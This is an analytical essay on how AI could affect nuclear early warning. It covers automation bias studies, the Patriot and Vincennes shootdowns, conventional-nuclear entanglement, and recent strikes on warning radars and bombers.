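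In one week of November 2026, computer failures hit seven large American organisations. Microsoft's email went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified information.

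Many people suspected an attack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe conspiracy theories spreading on social media. A *Fortune* headline on 17 November described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them, and the companies attributed them to ordinary causes such as a software bug or a faulty update.

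The NSA said its network had failed during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after organisations hurried to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had recently helped to find those flaws. The two explanations are compatible, since people often install fixes during maintenance.

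Consistent with Clayton's explanation, *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some fixes for flaws found by AI were causing system failures. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. AI can therefore contribute to what looks like an attack without running any of the systems that fail.

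At least one suspicion that month was right. On 24 November, news emerged that somebody had broken into an unclassified CIA system for publicly available intelligence, such as commercial satellite data. A person familiar with the case told the Associated Press that the breach had not involved classified information. It was unclear who was responsible or what they had accessed.

None of this set off a nuclear alarm, and the United States was not in a nuclear crisis. In a confrontation with China or Russia, the same week would have been much harder to interpret. The seven failures would look like separate pieces of evidence of an attack, even if several had the same innocent cause. Acton also notes that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for their own mistakes.

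Warning officers would be less likely to misread such a week if they knew which systems were due for urgent fixes. In the earlier example, a satellite blackout on a crisis day had about a one in three chance of being part of an attack. If hurried updates doubled the rate of innocent blackouts, that chance would fall to about one in five. An officer who still assumed the old rate would overestimate the danger of each blackout, and would see twice as many innocent ones.

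### Defences

The receiver of a message should be able to check who sent it and whether anybody has changed it. A digital signature, a code that the sender calculates from the message with a secret key, allows both checks. It would have exposed the false ship positions of 2021 if the ships had signed their reports. But a signature doesn't show that a message is true. A false report will still carry a valid signature if it comes from a satellite that misidentified a cloud as a missile, or from a computer that an intruder controls.

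Keeping warning networks separate from the internet and from ordinary military networks removes many ways for attackers to get in. Some remain because engineers still have to bring in updates and new parts. Stuxnet damaged a plant even though its control systems had no internet connection. Wehsener and colleagues recommend designing nuclear systems on the assumption that somebody has already broken in.

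Lin describes security tests of American weapons systems in which testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In some cases they could watch operators' screens and manipulate what the system did. Staff sometimes detected the testers but took no action. Most of the systems tested were not nuclear warning systems, which are probably better protected, and officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

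Lin also wants a simple, independent backup for the most essential functions, and wants engineers to run any new command system alongside the old one until the new one has been shown to work, despite the cost of the extra staff. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Lin argued that military leaders should accept fewer features, because every addition gives attackers another possible target. By that standard, AI has to improve warning enough to justify the complexity it adds.

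Lindsay recommends using different kinds of equipment, so that one flaw does not affect all of it. This variety makes systems harder to connect and more expensive to maintain. It is most valuable where data streams come together, which is where Schneider expects false data to do the most damage.

In November 1979, direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed that the simulated attack was not real. Such feeds could also expose a false attack that an intruder had inserted into the processing centre, but they would be less useful if the intruder had blinded the sensors.

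Urgent fixes also need care. If a warning centre runs two independent systems, engineers can update one, check that it works and only then update the other. The second system will keep its known flaw for a few more hours or days, but a bad update won't disable both systems at once.

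## Whether people catch the machine's errors

A second warning system, or a direct feed from the satellites, stops a false alarm only if somebody looks at it and trusts it over the main display. Duty officers did this in 1979 and 1980. But American crews with computerised air defences mistakenly shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and two friendly jets over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003.

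### Automation bias, trust and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. An officer may act on a false alarm even though the radar shows nothing (an error of commission), or overlook a real missile because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission).

An officer can accept a wrong output without being biased. If a program is right 99% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, the officer should normally accept the program's answer, and will occasionally be wrong as a result. This trust becomes bias when the officer gives too little weight to evidence that the program is wrong.

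Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an organisation's rules may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a rule may appear to have automation bias but have none, in which case the remedy is to change the rule.

Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who get repeated false alarms learn to ignore warnings or switch them off. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill while approaching Guam's airport, and 228 people died. The airport had software to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but US aviation officials had stopped it from covering the approach because it gave so many false warnings.

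Reducing alarm fatigue can make automation bias worse. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a filter removed most false missile tracks, operators would therefore have less reason to ignore the remaining tracks, but also less reason to question them.

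Officers would also have less practice dealing with false alarms. If AI cut NORAD's 1979–80 rate of serious false alarms tenfold, an officer who worked a fifth of all shifts for three years would have about an 85% chance of never facing one.

### What an officer needs to overrule a machine

To overrule a machine, an officer needs evidence that did not pass through its program, time to examine that evidence, and the authority to stop or delay the response without first getting permission. The officer also needs a reason to doubt the machine, such as an odd pattern on the screen or knowledge of how the program has failed before. Without such a reason, the officer may never look at the independent evidence, even if it is readily available.

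### What the experiments found

Research on automation bias began largely with cockpits and monitoring tasks, before modern AI. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. A year later, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were always correct.

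The largest study set in national security is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI then usually offered advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answers.

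People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the rise as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet know its limits.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is a poor measure of bias, because people who are bad at a task have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people got an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely better than chance.

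Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers checked whether the advice was right, using only the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

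Those percentages make both groups look better than they were. Judging by the trial counts, they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. For rounds where the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people more often distrust a good machine than trust a bad one. The figure is much weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including people who had already agreed with the AI.

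The cadets' advantage is probably real, but it may not come from military training. They volunteered for the survey, took it in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task (77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians). They were also students aged about 22, not warning officers.

The design probably also understates the danger in a warning centre, because participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas a warning officer normally sees the machine's classification first. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the AI had missed.

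The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. A warning display should therefore make rejecting an alert as easy as accepting it.

### Confidence scores and explanations

In both aircraft studies, the adviser was labelled either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. The label made almost no difference to the young civilians, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as well tested. The experimenters had made the advice equally likely to be wrong under either label, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on the label, though Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of well-judged trust.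 Trained people do seem to use statements of confidence in a system, but this helps them only if the statements are true.

Explanations of an AI's output have a mixed record. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer can check an explanation such as "the object accelerated between these two radar readings", but a fluent paragraph about why an attack is likely may only make the officer more confident, much as a polished report did in the case of the Chinese ship.

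### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each object and a person must approve the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks this degree of automation made sense for Safeguard but makes very little sense in the crowded sky where Patriot operates.

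The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 Iraq war, but only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. The 60 Patriot batteries in the field potentially had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this to Patriot's programmed description of such missiles. The description covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted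 it.

The crew then tried the identification system, which sends a radio signal that an aircraft answers with a code, but received no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

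The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had almost no contrary evidence, and the identification check appeared to support the computer, so it would be too simple to call this automation bias. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The rules and the training were more at fault than the crew's judgement. The Ministry of Defence inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

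Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a second look before anything could fire. Days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. A launcher fired at the false track. With no missile there to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

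Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war were against the two friendly jets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that tests had already shown the system misclassifying objects, but that crews' training had not covered this. Close calls had also been reported in the 1991 Gulf War, but because none ended in a shootdown, the army became more confident in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against it, and says a senior member of the army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

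The Army has since stopped using the automatic mode because of such incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script. After the second shootdown, Patriot crews had to get Air Force approval for every shot. This made friendly-fire deaths less likely but raised the risk of missing an attack, because a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get approval.

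### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the sensors correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed steadily to about 13,500 feet. But in the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

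By then most of the team believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military identification code, but it may have come from another aircraft. The operator's device had to be moved by hand to follow a target and may still have been pointing at the airport. Intelligence had also warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July. But one officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft was a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion.

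The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without checking it, although the altitude was on a small screen directly in front of him. He said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Several others also believed the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misperceive whatever doesn't fit the story they already believe.

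The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another, less psychological explanation. In its account, the computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The 1988 timeline partly supports this account. It shows an operator briefly calling up track 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Both explanations could be right, but the renumbering alone can't explain why a petty officer kept reporting a descent when the correct altitude was available on his own screen.

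The official investigation of the *Vincennes* doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the computer correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify aircraft types. The system measured altitude correctly, but its large displays could not show it, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. Crowe recommended adding a simple indication of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

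Senior officers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had ignored repeated warnings, and the captain had very little time.

A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was the best independent check and might have corrected the error. Its captain saw on radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be an airliner, but said nothing, assuming that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced system, could identify the aircraft better.

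Much the same thing happened in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets in the Red Sea, hitting one, after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. The two airmen in the jet that was hit ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's team wrongly believed its data link and identification system were working. Both had been failing for weeks. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Janes lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that nobody challenged the captain strongly enough.

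### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Patriot's semi-automatic mode has a human "in the loop", and its automatic mode has one "on the loop". Neither phrase specifies what the person can see, how much time they have or whether they know how the machine fails.

| Case | Independent evidence | Time | Authority to stop | Reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD displays, June 1980 | Direct satellite and radar feeds | Minutes, with reversible first steps | Yes | Erratic counts that differed between posts |
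| Tornado, 2003 | Very little | About one minute | Yes | Little; training encouraged trust |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Very little | Yes, but the officer misunderstood the controls | The Tornado shootdown days earlier |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Altitude on nearby screens; the *Sides* | Less than a minute | Yes | One suggestion of an airliner |

People had the authority to stop the response in every case, but that authority was not enough. The officers of the *Vincennes* also had good evidence available, but they had no time to sort through it and strongly expected an attack.

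American air-defence rules have required "positive human control" for decades. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

AI could help meet some of these needs. If it detects a launch two minutes sooner, officers could use that time to check the separate sensor readings, but they would lose this benefit if planners used the time to respond faster. Officers could also record their own reading of the raw data before seeing the AI's score, as participants in the aircraft studies did, although this would take up some of the time the AI saved.

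Armed forces can measure whether a human check works by giving officers a mix of correct and false AI alerts in exercises and counting how many of the false ones they reject. They would also have to count the correct alerts that officers reject, since an officer who dismissed everything would get a perfect score on false alarms. Airport security does something similar when its software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. For missile warning, these tests should run on a separate training system, for the same reasons that NORAD moved its tests off the live system.

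### How much the past record proves

The best argument for relying on people is that they have eventually dismissed every known nuclear false alarm. These include eight serious alarms: the six that led to American threat assessment conferences in Barrett and colleagues' record, the Soviet alarm that Petrov famously dismissed in 1983, and the Russian alarm of 1995.

People stopped all eight of these false alarms, but so small a sample is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a failure had led to a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it, so historians would find a perfect record whether people catch 99% of false alarms or only 70%.

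The survivorship argument has limits, because one officer's mistake would not necessarily start a war. Other people and procedures stood between the alarm and a launch, so smaller failures would still appear in the record. Some do, such as the bomber crews who started their engines twice in June 1980. NORAD's daily work is also better evidence than the famous stories, because Hart and Goldwater's count of conferences over possible threats included all the routine ones that staff ended at the lowest level.

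Shootdowns, by contrast, make crews look worse at catching errors than they are. Investigators wrote at length about the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries, but no one writes a report when a crew correctly holds fire on a friendly jet. Two mistakes in 11 Patriot engagements is a high error rate, but two in millions of possible sightings is a very low one. Neither rate measures how likely a crew is to reject a false alarm from the computer. To estimate that, armed forces would need to record every alarm, whether crews rejected it or acted on it.

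## Conventional forces mixed with nuclear forces

In a war between nuclear-armed countries, many of the missiles detected will be real. Besides rejecting false tracks, officers will have to work out what warheads the real missiles carry and where they are heading. If the officers guess wrong, a correct report of a conventional air raid can become a false alarm of a nuclear attack.

This mistake is most likely where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, meaning that they share sites, sensors, networks or missile types. Some researchers, such as Acton, Li and Zhao in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), also count the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces as entanglement, even if the two share nothing.

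### What the forces share

Many missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia's Iskander launchers fire both kinds of missile, and its Kh-101 cruise missile has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. Russia has used both the Iskander and the Kh-101 against Ukraine, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). In early 2026, images of debris confirmed that it had also fired the 9M729, a nuclear-capable cruise missile that was one reason the United States left an arms treaty in 2019.

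None of these missiles carried a nuclear warhead, so a country that detects one during a conventional war should assume it is conventionally armed unless other evidence suggests otherwise. But Ukraine's restraint isn't evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would react, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to fire back.

Some countries also base nuclear and conventional forces together. Some American and Russian ports host both submarines with nuclear weapons and submarines without them, and some Chinese missile bases have both nuclear and conventional brigades.

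Warning sensors often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American warning satellites, for example, also help to intercept conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them in a conventional war to protect its own satellites.

Headquarters and communications links can also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and conventional missiles can reach many of them. In the United States the two may become harder to separate, because the modernisation of nuclear command must fit a wider plan to connect all the armed services in one command network, as Hays notes.

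### Acton's argument

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made one of the best-known cases that entanglement could start a nuclear war nobody wanted. The version that Acton (2019) sets out in *For Better or for Worse* runs roughly like this:

1. Conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks are a growing threat to warning and command systems.
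2. The United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly rely on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations.
3. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups. (There is too little public information to judge the Russian and Chinese systems.)
4. All three countries are developing plans to attack an opponent's command and warning systems in a conventional war, because those systems help its conventional forces to fight.
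5. Such an attack would also damage the opponent's nuclear command system, even if the attacker had no interest in doing so. Acton calls this an "incidental attack".
6. The victim can't see the attacker's motive and may take the damage for the start of a nuclear attack.
7. The victim may then respond in a way that makes nuclear war more likely.

The last step is the most contested, and Acton and colleagues expect it to differ between countries. China and Russia worry that an American first strike could destroy much of their nuclear force and that missile defences could intercept the rest. If they lost radars or missiles in a conventional war, they might disperse their mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In extreme circumstances, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down.

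The United States could misread a missile strike on its warning satellites, just as it could a cyberattack on them. It also plans to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and intercepting missiles. That plan depends on good sensors, so losing them could push American leaders to act while they still could.

### The objection that nobody would choose to escalate

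Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that the theory that these weapons are destabilizing rests on "use it or lose it", the idea that a country about to lose its nuclear weapons would rather fire them. They call this a false dilemma. The country could also surrender, negotiate, hit back with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Firing first would nearly always be worse, because the opponent could retaliate with any weapons that survived.

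They also see a practical obstacle to a nuclear launch. A defender that detects a bomber 100 km away, flying at 1,000 km an hour, has six minutes to identify the aircraft, reach the national leader, get a decision, send the orders and launch. Once the bomber has dropped conventional bombs, the defender no longer has a reason to launch nuclear weapons.

Kroenig and Massa add that mixing forces can make a first strike less tempting. China's many dual-capable missiles, for example, give an attacker far more targets to destroy. They also looked at the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which dual-capable systems led to nuclear use.

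This is a strong objection to the idea that leaders would calmly choose to start a nuclear war. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that a false alarm could start one, because a leader who believes nuclear missiles are already on their way wouldn't think of launching as striking first.

Some of the safer options also carry risks. Perkovich (2026) points out that a government may change the readiness of its nuclear forces to prepare a launch, to send a warning or to help the weapons survive, and its opponent may struggle to tell which. Submarines leaving port and missiles leaving their bases could therefore set off the other side's alarm. Kroenig and Massa themselves accept that putting forces on alert, or letting lower-level commanders launch, could plausibly increase the risk of an accidental detonation.

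### A raid on a shared base

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a conventional war. One has an air base with fighters beside the runway and nuclear warheads in bunkers a kilometre away. Its warning software reports six missiles heading for the base.

The defender first has to judge whether the missiles exist. Suppose the enemy raids this base on 10% of nights, and the software reports 90% of raids but also gives a false report on 2% of quiet nights. By Bayes' rule, a report then has an 83% chance of being correct.

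The defender also has to judge what the missiles are meant to hit. Early in the flight, the predicted landing point is too uncertain to distinguish a runway from a bunker a kilometre away, so the defender must rely on beliefs about the enemy's plans. If 5% of raids on the base are aimed at the warheads, there is about a 4% chance that the report signals an attack on nuclear weapons, compared with zero at a base with only fighters.

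Suppose the country also lost a warning radar that afternoon, and that the enemy is five times as likely to destroy the radar before a raid on the warheads as before an ordinary raid. The probability that the raid is aimed at the warheads then rises from 4% to 17%.

| Situation | Chance the report is real | Chance a real raid is aimed at the warheads | Chance of an attack on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
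| Ordinary night of the war | 83% | 5% | 4% |
| After the loss of a radar | 83% | 21% | 17% |
| Ordinary night, with a tenth as many false reports | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| After the loss of a radar, with a tenth as many false reports | 98% | 21% | 20% |

Better detection software hardly helps here, because most of the remaining doubt is about the enemy's intentions. It even makes the alarm slightly more worrying, since more of the reports are real.

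The "five times" figure matters much more, and it depends on what the radar was for. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if American warning systems had only a nuclear role, an enemy would attack them only to prepare a nuclear strike. But an enemy also has an ordinary military reason to blind a sensor that helps intercept conventional missiles. The more useful the radar is in the conventional war, the closer the figure should be to one. An officer who thinks of the radar only as a nuclear warning system will overestimate the danger.

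Nearby nuclear weapons also make waiting more dangerous. If losing the warheads would be 50 times as bad as losing the fighters, the unlikely attack on the warheads accounts for nearly three-quarters of the expected loss. The defender therefore has good reason to move the warheads out of the bunkers before anyone knows whether the report is true. The enemy's satellites could then detect nuclear warheads being moved during a war, and its software might classify this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

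### China's DF-26

The DF-26 is a mobile Chinese missile that can reach the American island of Guam. In 2018 Acton and colleagues wrote that it reportedly has a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China has not published how many of its launchers have a nuclear role.

Nobody has fired a DF-26 in a war or attacked one, so the fears about it are hypothetical. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton as saying that American forces could mistake conventional DF-26s for nuclear ones, or hunt down and destroy nuclear ones they believed were conventional. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) calls the risk of misidentifying a weapon, especially before launch, underappreciated and growing.

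The danger is probably small in peacetime, because Chinese units do not routinely hold nuclear warheads, according to Kroenig and Massa. The units would receive warheads in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

### The strikes on Russian warning radars in 2024

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged at least one of the two early-warning radars at Armavir in southern Russia. A second attack targeted an early-warning radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory, apparently without damaging it. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) cites a Ukrainian intelligence source who said that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces. This is plausible for Armavir, which could probably detect some missiles fired at Crimea, but not for Orsk, whose radar faces Kazakhstan.

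Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, thought the damage had probably not weakened Russian warning very much, because other sensors provided some backup. Acton worried more that Russia would expect further attacks of this kind, or would believe that Washington had ordered the attacks in preparation for a nuclear war. If Russia doubted its own warning system, it might also be quicker to launch on a false alarm. Its doctrine already allowed nuclear use after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system.

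The United States officially expressed concern to Ukraine. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response", but no nuclear response followed. In November 2024, Russia published a new doctrine with broader conditions for nuclear use, including reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones crossing its border. SIPRI interprets the mention of drones as a sign of Russian concern about attacks like Ukraine's.

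It is unclear whether AI played a part in these strikes. SIPRI includes a warning radar among the targets of Ukraine's AI-enabled drones, but neither Liang nor Acton mentions AI in describing the strikes.

### The attack on Russian bombers in 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack several Russian air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukrainian sources counted 41 aircraft hit and at least 13 destroyed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, puts the number hit at about 15, based on independent analysts' checks of satellite images and other public evidence. Ukraine assessed that the damaged aircraft included some used for nuclear command, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

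AI's role is better documented here than in the radar strikes. People piloted the drones remotely, but according to Janes, Ukraine's security service told reporters that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes reports that Ukraine had trained software on old Russian planes in museums to find the bombers' weak spots. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that such programs are often simple and autopilots have existed for decades. There is no sign that AI had any part in the decision to attack nuclear-capable bombers.

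The fear was that Russia would treat the attack as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. Instead, Russian officials played down the damage, and Gough, writing 12 days later, had seen no major response. One reason may be that Russia depends much less on bombers than on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 200 of its 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases, and the bombers do not normally carry them.

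Gough worries that Ukraine will conclude it could attack missile silos or nuclear-armed submarines just as safely. Gough also worries that if influential politicians or the public believed a reported damage figure nearly three times too high, they might push for a much stronger response than the real damage would justify.

### India's strike on Nur Khan in 2025

On 10 May 2025, during four days of fighting with Pakistan, India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan confirmed the strike, and satellite images showed damage at the base.

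The fear was that Pakistan would see the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear command. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal to India or the United States, although the denial makes this hard to judge. Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

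Rumours also spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak. Indian officers have since said the army used AI to combine intelligence during the fighting, but there seems to be no public evidence that AI helped choose Nur Khan as a target.

### The radar in Qatar in 2026

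On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian attack damaged an AN/FPS-132 warning radar in Qatar, the same model as the American radar at Fylingdales in Britain. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that satellite images showed damage to at least one of its three arrays. Al Jazeera later published clearer photographs of the damage (The Aviationist, 2026). Iran claimed to have destroyed the radar.

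According to Army Recognition's *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*, the immediate fear was less warning time for missile attacks in the Gulf. The War Zone adds that losing such radars can have strategic effects beyond the region. The United States continued its conventional war, and there was no public sign of a nuclear alert. None of these accounts mentions AI in the attack.

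These four attacks give Kroenig and Massa only limited support. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, so Russia and the United States couldn't have mistaken their strikes for the start of a Ukrainian or Iranian nuclear attack. India has nuclear weapons, but the fighting ended on the day it struck Nur Khan. Acton's argument is mainly about a war between the United States and China or Russia, which would put far more pressure on both sides.

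### Targeting software that doesn't know what is nuclear

The American target file for the base at Minab did not record that part of the site had become a school. A file could just as easily fail to record that a bunker, radar or missile unit has a nuclear role. Software that ranks targets by military value might then put that target near the top of its list, because command bunkers and long-range missiles are also valuable in a conventional war.

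Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 with a nuclear role, and the files record that role for 95% of those 20. One nuclear target would be unmarked, and analysts in a fast campaign would have little time to find the omission, as at Minab.

Nuclear and conventional mobile missiles are even harder to tell apart. If nuclear and conventional DF-26s look the same, no image classifier can distinguish them. If a fifth of the launchers carried nuclear warheads and American forces destroyed ten at random, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them was nuclear-armed.

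Together, the strikes might also look like a campaign against nuclear forces, even if each one made sense on its own. People who approve the software's suggestions one at a time could easily miss the pattern. SIPRI expects AI to make nuclear forces easier to find and attack. It thinks large and varied arsenals will probably stay secure, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. These countries would then have more reason to fear that missiles approaching a nuclear base were meant to destroy their nuclear forces.

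There is no public case of targeting software selecting a nuclear site by mistake. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, warns in the Arms Control Association's journal that leaders making nuclear decisions may not know that AI in conventional systems has shaped their view of a crisis. He wants governments to trace these influences in advance because they may not have time during a crisis.

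### Keeping the two apart

The most thorough remedy would be to give nuclear forces their own missiles, bases and sensors. An attacker could then avoid them, and developers could train software to recognise them. But Acton and colleagues expect China to resist, because mixing the forces may deter American attacks on its conventional missiles and separating them could be hard to organise. Russia would struggle to afford the change.

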